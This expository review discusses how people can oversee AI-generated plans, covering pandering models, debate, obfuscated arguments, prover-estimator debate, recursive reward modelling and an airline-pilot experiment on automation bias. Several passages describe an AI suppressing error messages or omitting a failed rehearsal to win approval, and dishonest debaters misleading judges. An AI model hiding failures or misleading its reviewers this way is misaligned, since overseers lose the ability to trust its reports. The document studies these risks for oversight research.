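Real reviewers also know less than these voters. Lupia (1992) assumes that voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal and are unsure what the setter wants. In his model, as in real referendums, putting a measure on the ballot costs money and groups with known interests endorse or oppose it. Both can help voters. Someone who pays to propose a change must expect to gain from it, so voters can infer something about the size of the change from the expense. An AI system can write another plan for almost nothing, so the director learns little from the fact that it proposed one. She would learn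 more from an endorsement by the nurses who would carry out the plan.

### Recommending the plan most likely to be approved

A generator can distort its advice even when it agrees with the reviewer about which plan is better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the value of two projects and wants the decision-maker to choose the better one. The adviser and decision-maker disagree only about the option of doing neither, which has some value to the decision-maker and none to the adviser. A generator would be in the adviser's position if its training had rewarded it when people approved a good plan but not when they rejected every plan.

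Their worked example can be applied to the hospital. Suppose the weekend move is worth 1 if it goes very badly and 7 if it goes very well, while the staged move is worth either 4 or 6. All four combinations are equally likely. The generator knows the actual values, but the director doesn't. Keeping the old system is worth 5.25 to her.

Suppose first that the generator always recommends the better plan. It recommends the weekend move only when that move is worth 7, so the director accepts. It recommends the staged move whenever the weekend move is worth 1, and the staged move is then worth 5 on average. That is less than 5.25, so she turns it down and keeps the old system.

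The generator does better by changing what it recommends. If the staged move will always be refused, a weekend move worth 1 still earns it more than nothing. But if it recommended the weekend move every time, that plan would be worth only 4 on average and the director would refuse it too. The equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, lies in between:

- When the weekend move is worth 1 and the staged move 4, the generator recommends the weekend move 40% of the time. In every other case it recommends the better plan.
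- The director always accepts the weekend move. She accepts the staged move a quarter of the time and otherwise keeps the old system.

Because the generator now recommends the staged move less often when it is worth only 4, a recommendation of that move implies an average value of exactly 5.25, and the director is willing to accept it some of the time. Accepting it a quarter of the time makes the generator indifferent in the bad case, since a one-in-four chance of 4 is worth the same as a certain 1. Che and colleagues call this distortion pandering. The generator panders towards the weekend move even though its average value is lower, 4 against 5, because the direction of pandering depends on how good each plan looks once the director hears that it is the better one.

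The director gets 5.7 on average. If keeping the old system were worth slightly less than 5, she would get 6, because she would accept every recommendation and the generator would have no reason to distort any. A better fallback makes her worse off here, whereas in Romer and Rosenthal's model it protects the voter. Unlike their voters, the director can't see what a proposal is worth and has only the generator's recommendation.

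She could avoid the loss by promising to accept whatever the generator recommends, which would also give her 6. She would do slightly better by committing to accept the weekend move every time and the staged one a quarter of the time, as before. The generator could then recommend the better plan every time, and she would get about 6.1. Che and colleagues give 6.6, but she would get that much only if the fallback were itself worth 6.6. In their more general model, where values vary continuously, some pandering remains even under the best rule she could commit to.

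In the model, adding a second project, or improving one of the two, can make the other more acceptable, because beating a stronger rival is better evidence of quality. An adviser who can prove that another project exists never gains by hiding it. So although a reviewer's own comparison can't correct an error that affects both plans, a trustworthy statement that one plan beats another is some evidence that the plan is good in absolute terms. These results depend on the adviser and the decision-maker agreeing about which project is better. A generator with a stake in one particular plan could gain by hiding the others.

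### When the reviewer sees only part of what happens

In all these models, the reviewer at least understands how her information relates to the truth. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who judge an AI system's work from an incomplete record and may misread what is missing. The system learns from these judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Lang and colleagues assume that people choose according to what they believe happened, with some random error.

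In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can run a command that suppresses error messages. When two runs fail but only one log shows the error, the person comparing these alternatives prefers the run with the suppressed error because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

Whether a generator gains by hiding a failed rehearsal depends on how suspicious the reviewer is. If it reports that a rehearsal of the hospital's copying job failed, the director rates the result at −5. If it reports nothing, she thinks either that there was no rehearsal, which she rates at 0, or that the generator hid a failure, which she rates at −6. She will therefore rate silence above a reported failure unless she thinks concealment is more than 83% likely, and few people would be that suspicious of a missing paragraph.

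Too much suspicion leads to a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages that the person would rather not read. If the person assumes that no message means the assistant skipped the step, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call hiding failures to look better "deceptive inflation" and giving up too much to look good "overjustification". They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

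They prove that if the same events always produce the same record, and training finds the behaviour that looks best but isn't, at least one of these problems must occur. More comparisons don't help, because the proof already allows for unlimited data.

One remedy is to model what the person can't see and interpret their feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while the adjusted training produced it in three versions, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The adjustment can't recover preferences between actions that leave the same record. If a successful installation looks identical whether or not error messages were switched off, comparisons can't show how much the person minds switching them off.

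Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the remedy further. In an earlier experiment they discuss, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the praise as a reward for grasping. Lang and Forré work out when this correction recovers everything the person wants. Roughly, the person's beliefs have to vary enough across all the records to separate the features they care about. The work is theoretical, and their suggestion of using large AI models to represent a person's beliefs is preliminary.

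These results are about training, but they also matter for a single approval, because a generator trained this way may have learned to leave out failures. The director could ask for the complete record of every rehearsal, or have her own engineers run a rehearsal themselves.

### Using several generators

Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals. If anyone could propose a budget, voters could hold out for one closer to what they wanted. The natural counterpart for plans is to ask several generators for alternatives, and debate goes further by making the generators compete.

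In the worked example, suppose a second generator also finds 80% of the better plans, independently of the first, and the reviewer judges each alternative separately. The chance that an unflagged proposal is poor falls from 16% to 8%. But, as with extra checks on a single plan, the share of good proposals she wrongly flags also rises, from 10% to 19%. With ten generators, she would wrongly flag 65% of good proposals unless she demanded stronger evidence before changing her mind.

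Independence is also hard to get. Two systems trained on similar data may overlook the same plan, and if the second generator always offered what the first did, the figure would stay at 16%. Competition doesn't fix the incomplete record either. If both generators win approval by looking good to the same director, both gain by leaving out the failed rehearsal.

### The right to reject every plan

A reviewer who can tell how good a plan is and can refuse every plan has more power than she might expect. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, model a principal who asks an agent to search for a solution. The agent examines n candidates, each with one value for the principal and another for the agent, and proposes one. The principal sees only that candidate, but before the search starts she can announce a minimum value and commit to rejecting anything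 below it.

Suppose there are ten candidate plans whose values to the director are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and rejecting everything is worth 0. If she searched herself, the best of the ten would be worth about 91 on average. An agent with exactly opposite preferences, free to choose, would choose the worst, worth about 9 on average. But suppose she announces that she will reject anything below 75. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten plans passes, and the agent will then propose a passing plan because it gets nothing from a rejection. She therefore gets at least about 71 on average (0.94 × 75).

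Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a well-chosen minimum always secures at least half of what the principal would get from her own search, however different the agent's interests are. The guarantee rises to about 63% when the principal's and agent's values are independent and vary continuously. To set the minimum, she has to know how many candidates the agent examined, but not how much the agent would gain from each. This is a reason to ask an AI generator for a record of its search along with the plan.

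*Delegated Online Search* (2022) shows that the guarantee depends heavily on how the search works. When the agent meets n candidates one at a time, the principal may be able to secure only a fraction of order 1/n of her best option's value. If the agent may propose up to k options, the fraction rises to order k/n, so five proposals can give a guarantee roughly five times as good as one. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of costly search, describes versions in which the principal pays part of the agent's search costs.

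All of this requires the principal to judge accurately what a proposed plan is worth to her, and the director often can't. A generator that can predict her errors could meet her minimum of 75 with a plan that only looks that good, and the more plans it searches, the more likely it is to find one. Che and colleagues note that their problem would become trivial if the decision-maker could see a project's value after the recommendation. So the right to reject works well against a generator with different interests when the principal can see a plan's quality, but it can itself cause pandering when she can't.

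Her threat also has to be believable. The director would be tempted to accept a plan worth 60 if her fallback were worth 0. If the generator can predict that, her minimum won't affect what it proposes, and she is back in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's voters. A hospital board could make the threat more believable by writing the minimum standard into its rules before anyone asks for plans. It could also improve the fallback by paying the supplier to support the old system for another year. In Che and colleagues' model, a better fallback could backfire, so improving it would make most sense when the director can check a plan's quality herself.

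### Alternatives that the reviewer asks for

The director can also ask for a specific alternative, as users of Krarup and colleagues' planner did. This helps most when the generator finds good plans but doesn't show them. It helps less when the generator can't find them, unless her question leads it to search among plans it hadn't covered.

If she asks for a trial on one ward, the generator could propose a trial that takes nine months and costs more than the full move, and she might conclude that trials are a bad idea. To guard against this, she could give the same request to a second generator or ask an engineer why the trial needs nine months.

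## Theory of debate and recursive review as ways to compare plans

When a generator claims that a trial on one ward would take nine months, the director needs someone who knows enough to dispute it. In debate, a second AI system does that job, and it wins only if it persuades her. In the holiday example, one system argued for Alaska and the other for Bali, so the traveller compared a proposal with an alternative while the two systems argued about the difference.

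Irving and colleagues define the game as follows:

1. Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. That system wins and the other loses.

People who argue often concede points and change their minds, but these rules penalize both. If the first system had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", it would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debate also continues after the judge feels sure, as the traveller might have about Bali before she heard about the passport. It ends when one system no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

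Writing out every argument about two hospital plans, with every reply to every reply, would fill a book. A debate follows a single path through these arguments, which the debaters choose. If both debaters are skilled, the result on that path is evidence about the rest of the arguments, just as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which of them is stronger.

### Why the honest side might win

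The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the debaters see a photograph and the judge doesn't. One debater says a certain spot is a cat's green eye. The other has to pretend the animal is a dog, so it calls the spot a blade of grass. But grass would also show green above or below the spot, and the liar has to explain why there is none. Each new lie has to fit more facts, while the honest debater needs to find only one fact that doesn't fit. If lying is harder, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting, and later experiments have measured how often judges of real debates get the answer right.

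They also give a mathematical argument, which replaces the human judge with an algorithm. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the class of questions called P. If one system may supply evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then reply, the judge can settle any question of the form

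∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is some argument x about the question q that the judge H still accepts after every possible reply y. Each further round adds another "some argument" or "every reply" to this condition. When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

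The hospital's copying schedule shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose one system claims that the 4,000 jobs need 50 hours of copying in total. It must also state totals for the first 2,000 jobs and the last 2,000. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first system then splits that half in the same way, and after 12 rounds one job remains. The judge only has to check 12 additions and time one copy. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

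The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the copying example, the opponent has to know which half is wrong every time. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list ways human judges may fall short. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Judges may be able to follow only a few statements at a time in a debate of 100, and a debater may slip in a faulty step that uses terms the judge doesn't know. There should be a level of judging skill above which debate works well, but Irving and colleagues do not know whether people reach it.

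### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from 2020 in which people served as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers fixed this by saving a copy of each debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. They also had the debaters argue about which of two answers was better, because whether a single claim is true can depend on how one reads it.

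They could not fix the problem they call obfuscated arguments, in which a long chain of steps contains a few fatal errors and neither debater knows where they are. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater picks a number X of suitable size and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a standard test that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

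A judge could probably learn to distrust that argument because it looks different from an honest one, but in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could not tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. A hospital plan could raise the same problem. Suppose the case for the staged move has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. If the director checks 50 steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the error. If all 1,000 steps were true but the opponent insisted that one was wrong and that it couldn't tell which, she would see almost the same debate. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small step to side with the honest debater.

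Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would defeat it. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

### Debate with probabilities

One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that under such rules the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even when its computing power is limited. But the debater must write every step in a form that people can judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

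Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by giving the two systems different jobs. A prover defends a conclusion, and an estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover states a conclusion, for example that the staged move is feasible. The estimator gives a probability that this is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the conclusion into a few smaller claims.
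3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to fail together. If these imply a different probability for the conclusion, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the change and loses if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with that claim. Later rounds carry larger rewards.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

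If the prover splits its conclusion into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which, the estimator can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator was wrong about it by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

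Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that can limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way without using much more computation than the prover does. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each claim added to a round, so a prover can't put 50 claims into one round.

The honest prover needs a stable argument to win. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each of its claims has at most an ε chance of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If the staged move works only when all ten of its steps work, ρ is 10, and a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 10% chance of failure. Suppose instead that the argument for the move is that 20 of 30 similar hospitals did better with one. Five of those 20 reports would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4, and a 1%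 chance of error in each report means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. A less stable argument also needs more debates to produce a useful training signal. With three rounds of splitting, the number is on the order of ρ³, which is 1,000 for the first argument and 64 for the second.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper, which had defined stability differently. In the corrected version, a dishonest prover does badly on average whether or not its argument is stable. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable also loses, so the method sometimes rejects a conclusion that both systems have correctly identified as true. For the director, this would mean being unable to approve a good plan.

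The guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every smaller claim it makes, and the person to judge the last claim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement as an open problem, along with information that debaters might hide in their choice of claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes the related point that debaters can follow every rule honestly and still reveal information through the transcript that nobody wants disclosed. The guarantee also concerns rewards averaged over many debates, so it supports using the method for training more than it supports trusting any single approval.

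### Splitting the judgement among helpers

The director could also divide the question herself and get help with the parts. Leike and colleagues propose a version of this called recursive reward modelling. A reward model is a model trained to predict people's ratings, and developers use its predictions to train another system. For the hospital, the process might go like this:

1. Engineers rate short reports on narrow matters, such as whether two copying jobs need the same server at once. Their ratings train a reward model, which in turn trains a helper to write such reports.
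2. The director reads the helper's reports next to complete plans for moving the records, and rates the plans. Her ratings train a second reward model, which trains a planner.
3. The planner then helps somebody else evaluate a harder plan, such as one for every hospital in the region.

Leike and colleagues warn that success is not guaranteed and describe the approach as a research direction.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed, trains a model on answers instead of ratings. In the simplest version, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it, a person answers a question with access to a model, and the model then learns to imitate the result. The director would start with "Is the staged move safer than the weekend move?" and split it into smaller questions:

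- Can the link keep medication lists identical in both systems?
- How many mistakes will six weeks of double entry cause?
- Can staff return to the old records if something breaks?

A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer them, and she combines the answers into one. If a smaller question is still too hard, she splits it again. The model then trains on the original question and her combined answer until it can answer questions of that kind in one step. She can then use the improved model to help with harder questions. Christiano and colleagues reported that the method learned complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, where an exact answer exists.

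*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that this closely resembles debate, which also narrows a difficult question until a person can check what remains. In theory, both methods can reach the same class of questions, PSPACE. In amplification, though, the director has to think of the smaller questions, and she might never ask whether the pharmacy's machines can connect to both systems, while a debater who would win by mentioning the machines has a reason to do so. Debate can also need fewer steps. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, a debate needs only two statements if the judge can compare any pair, while amplification needs about ten levels of comparisons. Irving and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if developers train the question-asking system to expose mistakes in the answers.

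### How errors build up across levels

Suppose the director splits her question into three, splits each of those into three, and does so once more, which gives helpers 27 small questions to answer. Each answer has a 98% chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and the final answer is right only if all 27 are. If she combines the answers perfectly, the chance of a correct answer is 94% for each question one level up, 83% for each question above those, and 58% (0.98²⁷) for the original question. If she instead has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each of the 13 steps where she combines answers, the chance for the original question falls to 45%.

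Reviewing the helpers' answers can correct much of this error. If a second helper checks each small answer and corrects 80% of the mistakes without adding any, and she again combines the answers perfectly, the chance of a correct final answer rises from 58% to 90%. A third helper that corrects 80% of the mistakes the second one missed raises it to 98%. These gains are the argument for recursive review, but as with several generators, they depend on the helpers making independent mistakes. With three copies of one model, the figure could stay close to 58%. In amplification, the model also learns from the combined answers, so the next round's helper can learn any mistake that survives review.

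The example is pessimistic in one way, because a real conclusion may not need every answer to be right. If the director learns that staff can return to the old records within an hour, an error in the estimate of copying time matters less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability.

### Questions that stay hard when split

Decomposition helps only if it eventually reaches questions that people can answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that it always will. They discuss AI systems that do safety research and the people who must decide from a large body of results whether the next system is safe to deploy. Much of this work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some of it. Splitting such a task leaves some pieces with the same problem. For example, one piece might be to decide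 how relevant a particular experiment is to the system in question, and experts may disagree about that too.

The director would face a similar question if another hospital, with half as many wards and newer software, had completed a staged move without trouble. She could check both differences, but she would still have to decide how relevant its success was to her own hospital. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of the research they discuss, and they offer arguments about it but no experiment.

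Their second objection is about combining the answers. Suppose the hospital runs ten rehearsals of the staged move and all ten succeed. Each success is twice as likely if the plan is sound as if it isn't, and the director starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the rehearsals are independent, she should now be 99.9% confident that the plan is sound (odds of 1,024 to 1). But if all ten used the same test data, which left out the allergy records, the last nine may add nothing, in which case she should be only 67% confident, even though no single rehearsal report is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, have no satisfactory way to handle such shared uncertainty, and that work by copies of one AI model will have more of it.

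Prover-estimator debate addresses part of this objection. The estimator can report that several claims are likely to fail together, and the definition of stability covers every pattern of shared error. But the method assumes that each claim is either true or false, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with smaller questions whose answers are probabilities.

### What a person's checks can guarantee

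Zhang and colleagues take the person's own mistakes into account. In their model, one AI system defends a claim and a reviewer, who may make mistakes, chooses what to check. The central quantity is the false-pass bound, q, the highest chance that a correctly performed check will pass a false claim, whatever the AI system says. If the reviewer performs each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound for the check as she really performs it is

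q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The formula allows for the worst case, in which every check she gets wrong passes the false claim. The chance that a false claim survives n checks is then at most q̄ⁿ. A true claim survives with probability at least cⁿ if the AI system always supplies what she asks for. Zhang and colleagues prove that both bounds hold even if the AI system adapts its answers during the review.

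Suppose the director performs 98% of her checks correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. The number of checks she needs depends heavily on how likely each one is to expose a false claim.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 55% |
| 25% | 11 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 90% |

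If her checks are weak, she would do better to look for a stronger one than to do more of them. For example, she could rehearse the plan with real records instead of reviewing it on paper.

Splitting a check into smaller ones can also help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways, requiring the same total effort, for a person to check the product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices directly is an exact test, but people make mistakes doing it, and the upper bound on the probability of accepting a wrong product is 6.2%. Five easier randomised checks lower that bound to 3.3%, which meets a 5% target. However, these results depend on assumptions about how reliably people do each check. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its bound falls to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

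To use these bounds, the reviewer has to know q. If the claim is that a plan meets every requirement on a list, she can determine q by drawing requirements at random, since the AI system can't predict which she will draw. If she follows her suspicions instead, a clever system could steer her away from the flaw. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the two, with a fixed chance of a random draw in each round. Neither approach protects her against a requirement that is missing from the list.

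### What plans add to the difficulty

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only claims that are definitely true or false, such as "no two jobs use the same server at once." "The staged move is better" doesn't qualify until somebody says what counts as better. The hospital could agree on five criteria and their weights before seeing any plans, and the systems could then debate which plan scores higher. The result would depend on the weights, and a debate about the scores would not show whether the weights were right.

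Most of the criteria would also concern events that haven't happened. Irving and colleagues' method for splitting a long calculation works when each step has only one possible result. When chance is involved, a dishonest debater can choose an unlikely result at every step. It might describe a staged move in which a server fails, the spare arrives late and two engineers fall ill. If the story includes ten such events, each with an independent 30% chance, each event is believable, but the chance that all ten happen is about six in a million. The opponent can reply with an equally plausible story in which everything goes well, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

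Asking debaters for probabilities helps only if their answers are scored properly. Barnes and Christiano consider an event with a 98% chance of happening. If an honest debater says 98%, a dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge favours whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They propose a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence so heavily in the other 2% of cases that the honest debater scores better on average. The rule still requires someone to determine whether the event happened, which nobody will ever do for a plan the director rejects.

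The staged move may protect more records while exhausting the nurses, and reviewers who agree on the facts can disagree about whether that is worth it. Leike and colleagues leave aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to weigh one person's against another's. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that two options are too different to rank. In the holiday debate, the opponent would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset for the traveller. If the judge accepts such arguments too readily, debaters will make this argument about every choice. That would be easy to notice, but it would be harder to notice if the judge picked a winner when the director needed to weigh the nurses' exhaustion against the records herself.

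## Experiments in which people judged machine-generated plans

The theoretical models assume a value for how often the director recognises a better plan, but experiments can measure it. In an experiment close to her task, described in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. Some of the pilots had a computer that suggested its own route. That route was sometimes good and once deliberately poor, so the experiment shows both what an alternative can add and how it can affect a reviewer's judgement.

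### The flight-planning experiment

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. In each case, the flight had recently taken off and its planned route led towards thunderstorms, and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do. The planned route was the proposed plan, and in most cases it was clearly a bad one.

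A map showed the planned route with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The software could hold up to four routes at once, and it calculated the arrival time, the remaining fuel and the most economical altitudes for each. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as their choices.

Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software:

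- In the sketching version, the pilot drew every new route himself by clicking on navigation points.
- In the request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, he had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. The instructions said he could take that route, keep the original or develop his own.

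The researchers knew that the computer treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route as clear even if the route passed right beside a forecast storm that might grow or move.

The table gives the number of pilots, out of the ten in each group. A "kind" of route is a general direction, such as north of the storm. A pilot counted as having examined a kind of route if he put a specific route of that kind on the screen.

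| | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, or drew the same one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: examined more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: did not take the better, northern way | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: examined both north and south | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: examined more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

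### When the computer's route was good

In Case 1, a line of storms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer flew it. That route turned south close to the edge of the forecast storm, while most of the pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther away.

Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to sketching, which requires pilots to choose a route one leg at a time. At one navigation point, the pilots who sketched could turn towards the destination or continue along the north side of the storm, and they had to zoom in on the map to decide. They then saw how close the turn would take them to the storm, and several began to wonder aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. All but two of the pilots with a computer-made route looked at it on the national map, where it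 seemed fine, and never considered that choice separately.

None of these routes was a mistake, but the finished alternative spared the pilots the work during which other pilots noticed a risk. The same could happen to the hospital director. If she had to schedule the staged move herself, she would have to ask what happens when one ward overruns into the next ward's slot, but she may never ask this if the generator gives her a complete schedule.

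The researchers had overlooked the same thing. They had designed Case 3 to test the effect of forecast uncertainty, but didn't realise it would affect Case 1 until they saw the results.

In Case 2, the pilots had two plausible ways around a storm on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The southern way was tempting because that part of the storm looked smaller, but it had headwinds, while the northern way had tailwinds. Southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route, and three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. Every pilot in the automatic group chose a northern route.

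This is the clearest benefit of a machine-generated alternative in the experiment, but it didn't come from better checking. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group went the better way, but only three of the ten looked at the winds, compared with seven in the sketching group. The computer had already taken the winds into account, so the pilots benefited whether or not they understood why its route was better. If it had used the wrong winds, most of the request group would have had no way to notice.

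### When the computer's route was poor

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with storms scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The best option was to go west, but the computer automatically suggested a route to the east, which passed between two severe storms that might merge and very close to the forecast position of an intense storm. Layton and colleagues chose the case because they knew the suggestion would be poor.

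Three pilots in the request group chose the eastern route, which the computer produced if a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose it, compared with one of the ten in the sketching group. From this comparison, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, the version of the study that NASA holds, that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route.

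Making people do the planning themselves doesn't guarantee a good plan either. The sketching pilot had no suggestion to follow and drew the poor route himself, choosing at each point whichever next leg kept him farther from the nearest storm. Each choice made sense, but together they took him east, and he never compared that direction with going west. Another sketching pilot flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route would have needed.

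Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group examined more than one kind of route, so at least three of the four who chose the poor suggestion had not accepted it without thinking. They had first looked at a different kind of route, as a reviewer with an alternative is supposed to do.

One pilot compared the computer's eastern route with the original, then looked at the weather and sketched a western route. When he checked his route for turbulence, the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer to go west.

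Layton and colleagues identify two steps in this and similar sessions. The pilot first rejected the rival route on a single criterion, without comparing the two routes overall. He then accepted the computer's route because no other plausible route was left. He did not ask at either step whether the storms around the eastern route might behave differently from the forecast. The researchers argue that calling this over-reliance explains too little, because the pilots did generate and evaluate alternatives but went about it in a flawed way.

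The choice of criterion also favoured the computer's route. The computer had selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along it, so a western route with forecast turbulence was bound to do worse on that criterion. The eastern route's main weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and the display gave no figure for that risk. This resembles Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse, in which the plan that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated.

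Suppose the hospital's generator searches for the plan with the fewest forecast ward-hours on paper. The director sketches her own plan, finds that its forecast is higher, and approves the generator's. She has compared the two plans without checking whether the forecasts are reliable. To avoid this, she would have to judge both plans on something the generator wasn't optimising, such as how easily staff could recover if the copying ran late.

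The number of routes these pilots compared was a poor guide to how well they reviewed them. In Case 1, pilots who received a suggestion examined fewer kinds of route than those who drew their own. In Case 3, they examined more kinds but chose the poor route more often. An audit that counted the alternatives each pilot opened would have rated the pilots who received a suggestion highest in Case 3, where they did worst.

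### How much the numbers can bear

With ten pilots in each group, chance could easily produce a difference between one and four. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, meaning that if the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the automatic suggestion to about 60 points against it. An experiment would need between 30 and 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference between true rates of 10% and 40%.

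The benefit in Case 2 is also less certain than it looks. Layton and colleagues report a significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.044), but they used a chi-square test, which is unreliable when the expected counts are this low. An exact test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Case 1 provides good evidence that a ready-made route changed what the pilots chose. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the computer's route, while two of the ten sketching pilots drew the same one (exact test, p ≈ 0.005). The evidence that a ready-made route improved pilots' choices in Case 2 and worsened them in Case 3 is suggestive but much weaker.

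The cases came in a fixed order, so the automatic group had already seen two good suggestions when they reached the poor one, and they may have learned to trust the computer. A different order might have made them more suspicious. The order was realistic, though, because a generator that people keep using will usually have been right before it is badly wrong.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an otherwise identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) drew on both the dispatchers and the pilots and concluded that a suggestion shown early, while a person is still working out the problem, affects how that person understands the situation and evaluates the other options. A poor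 suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

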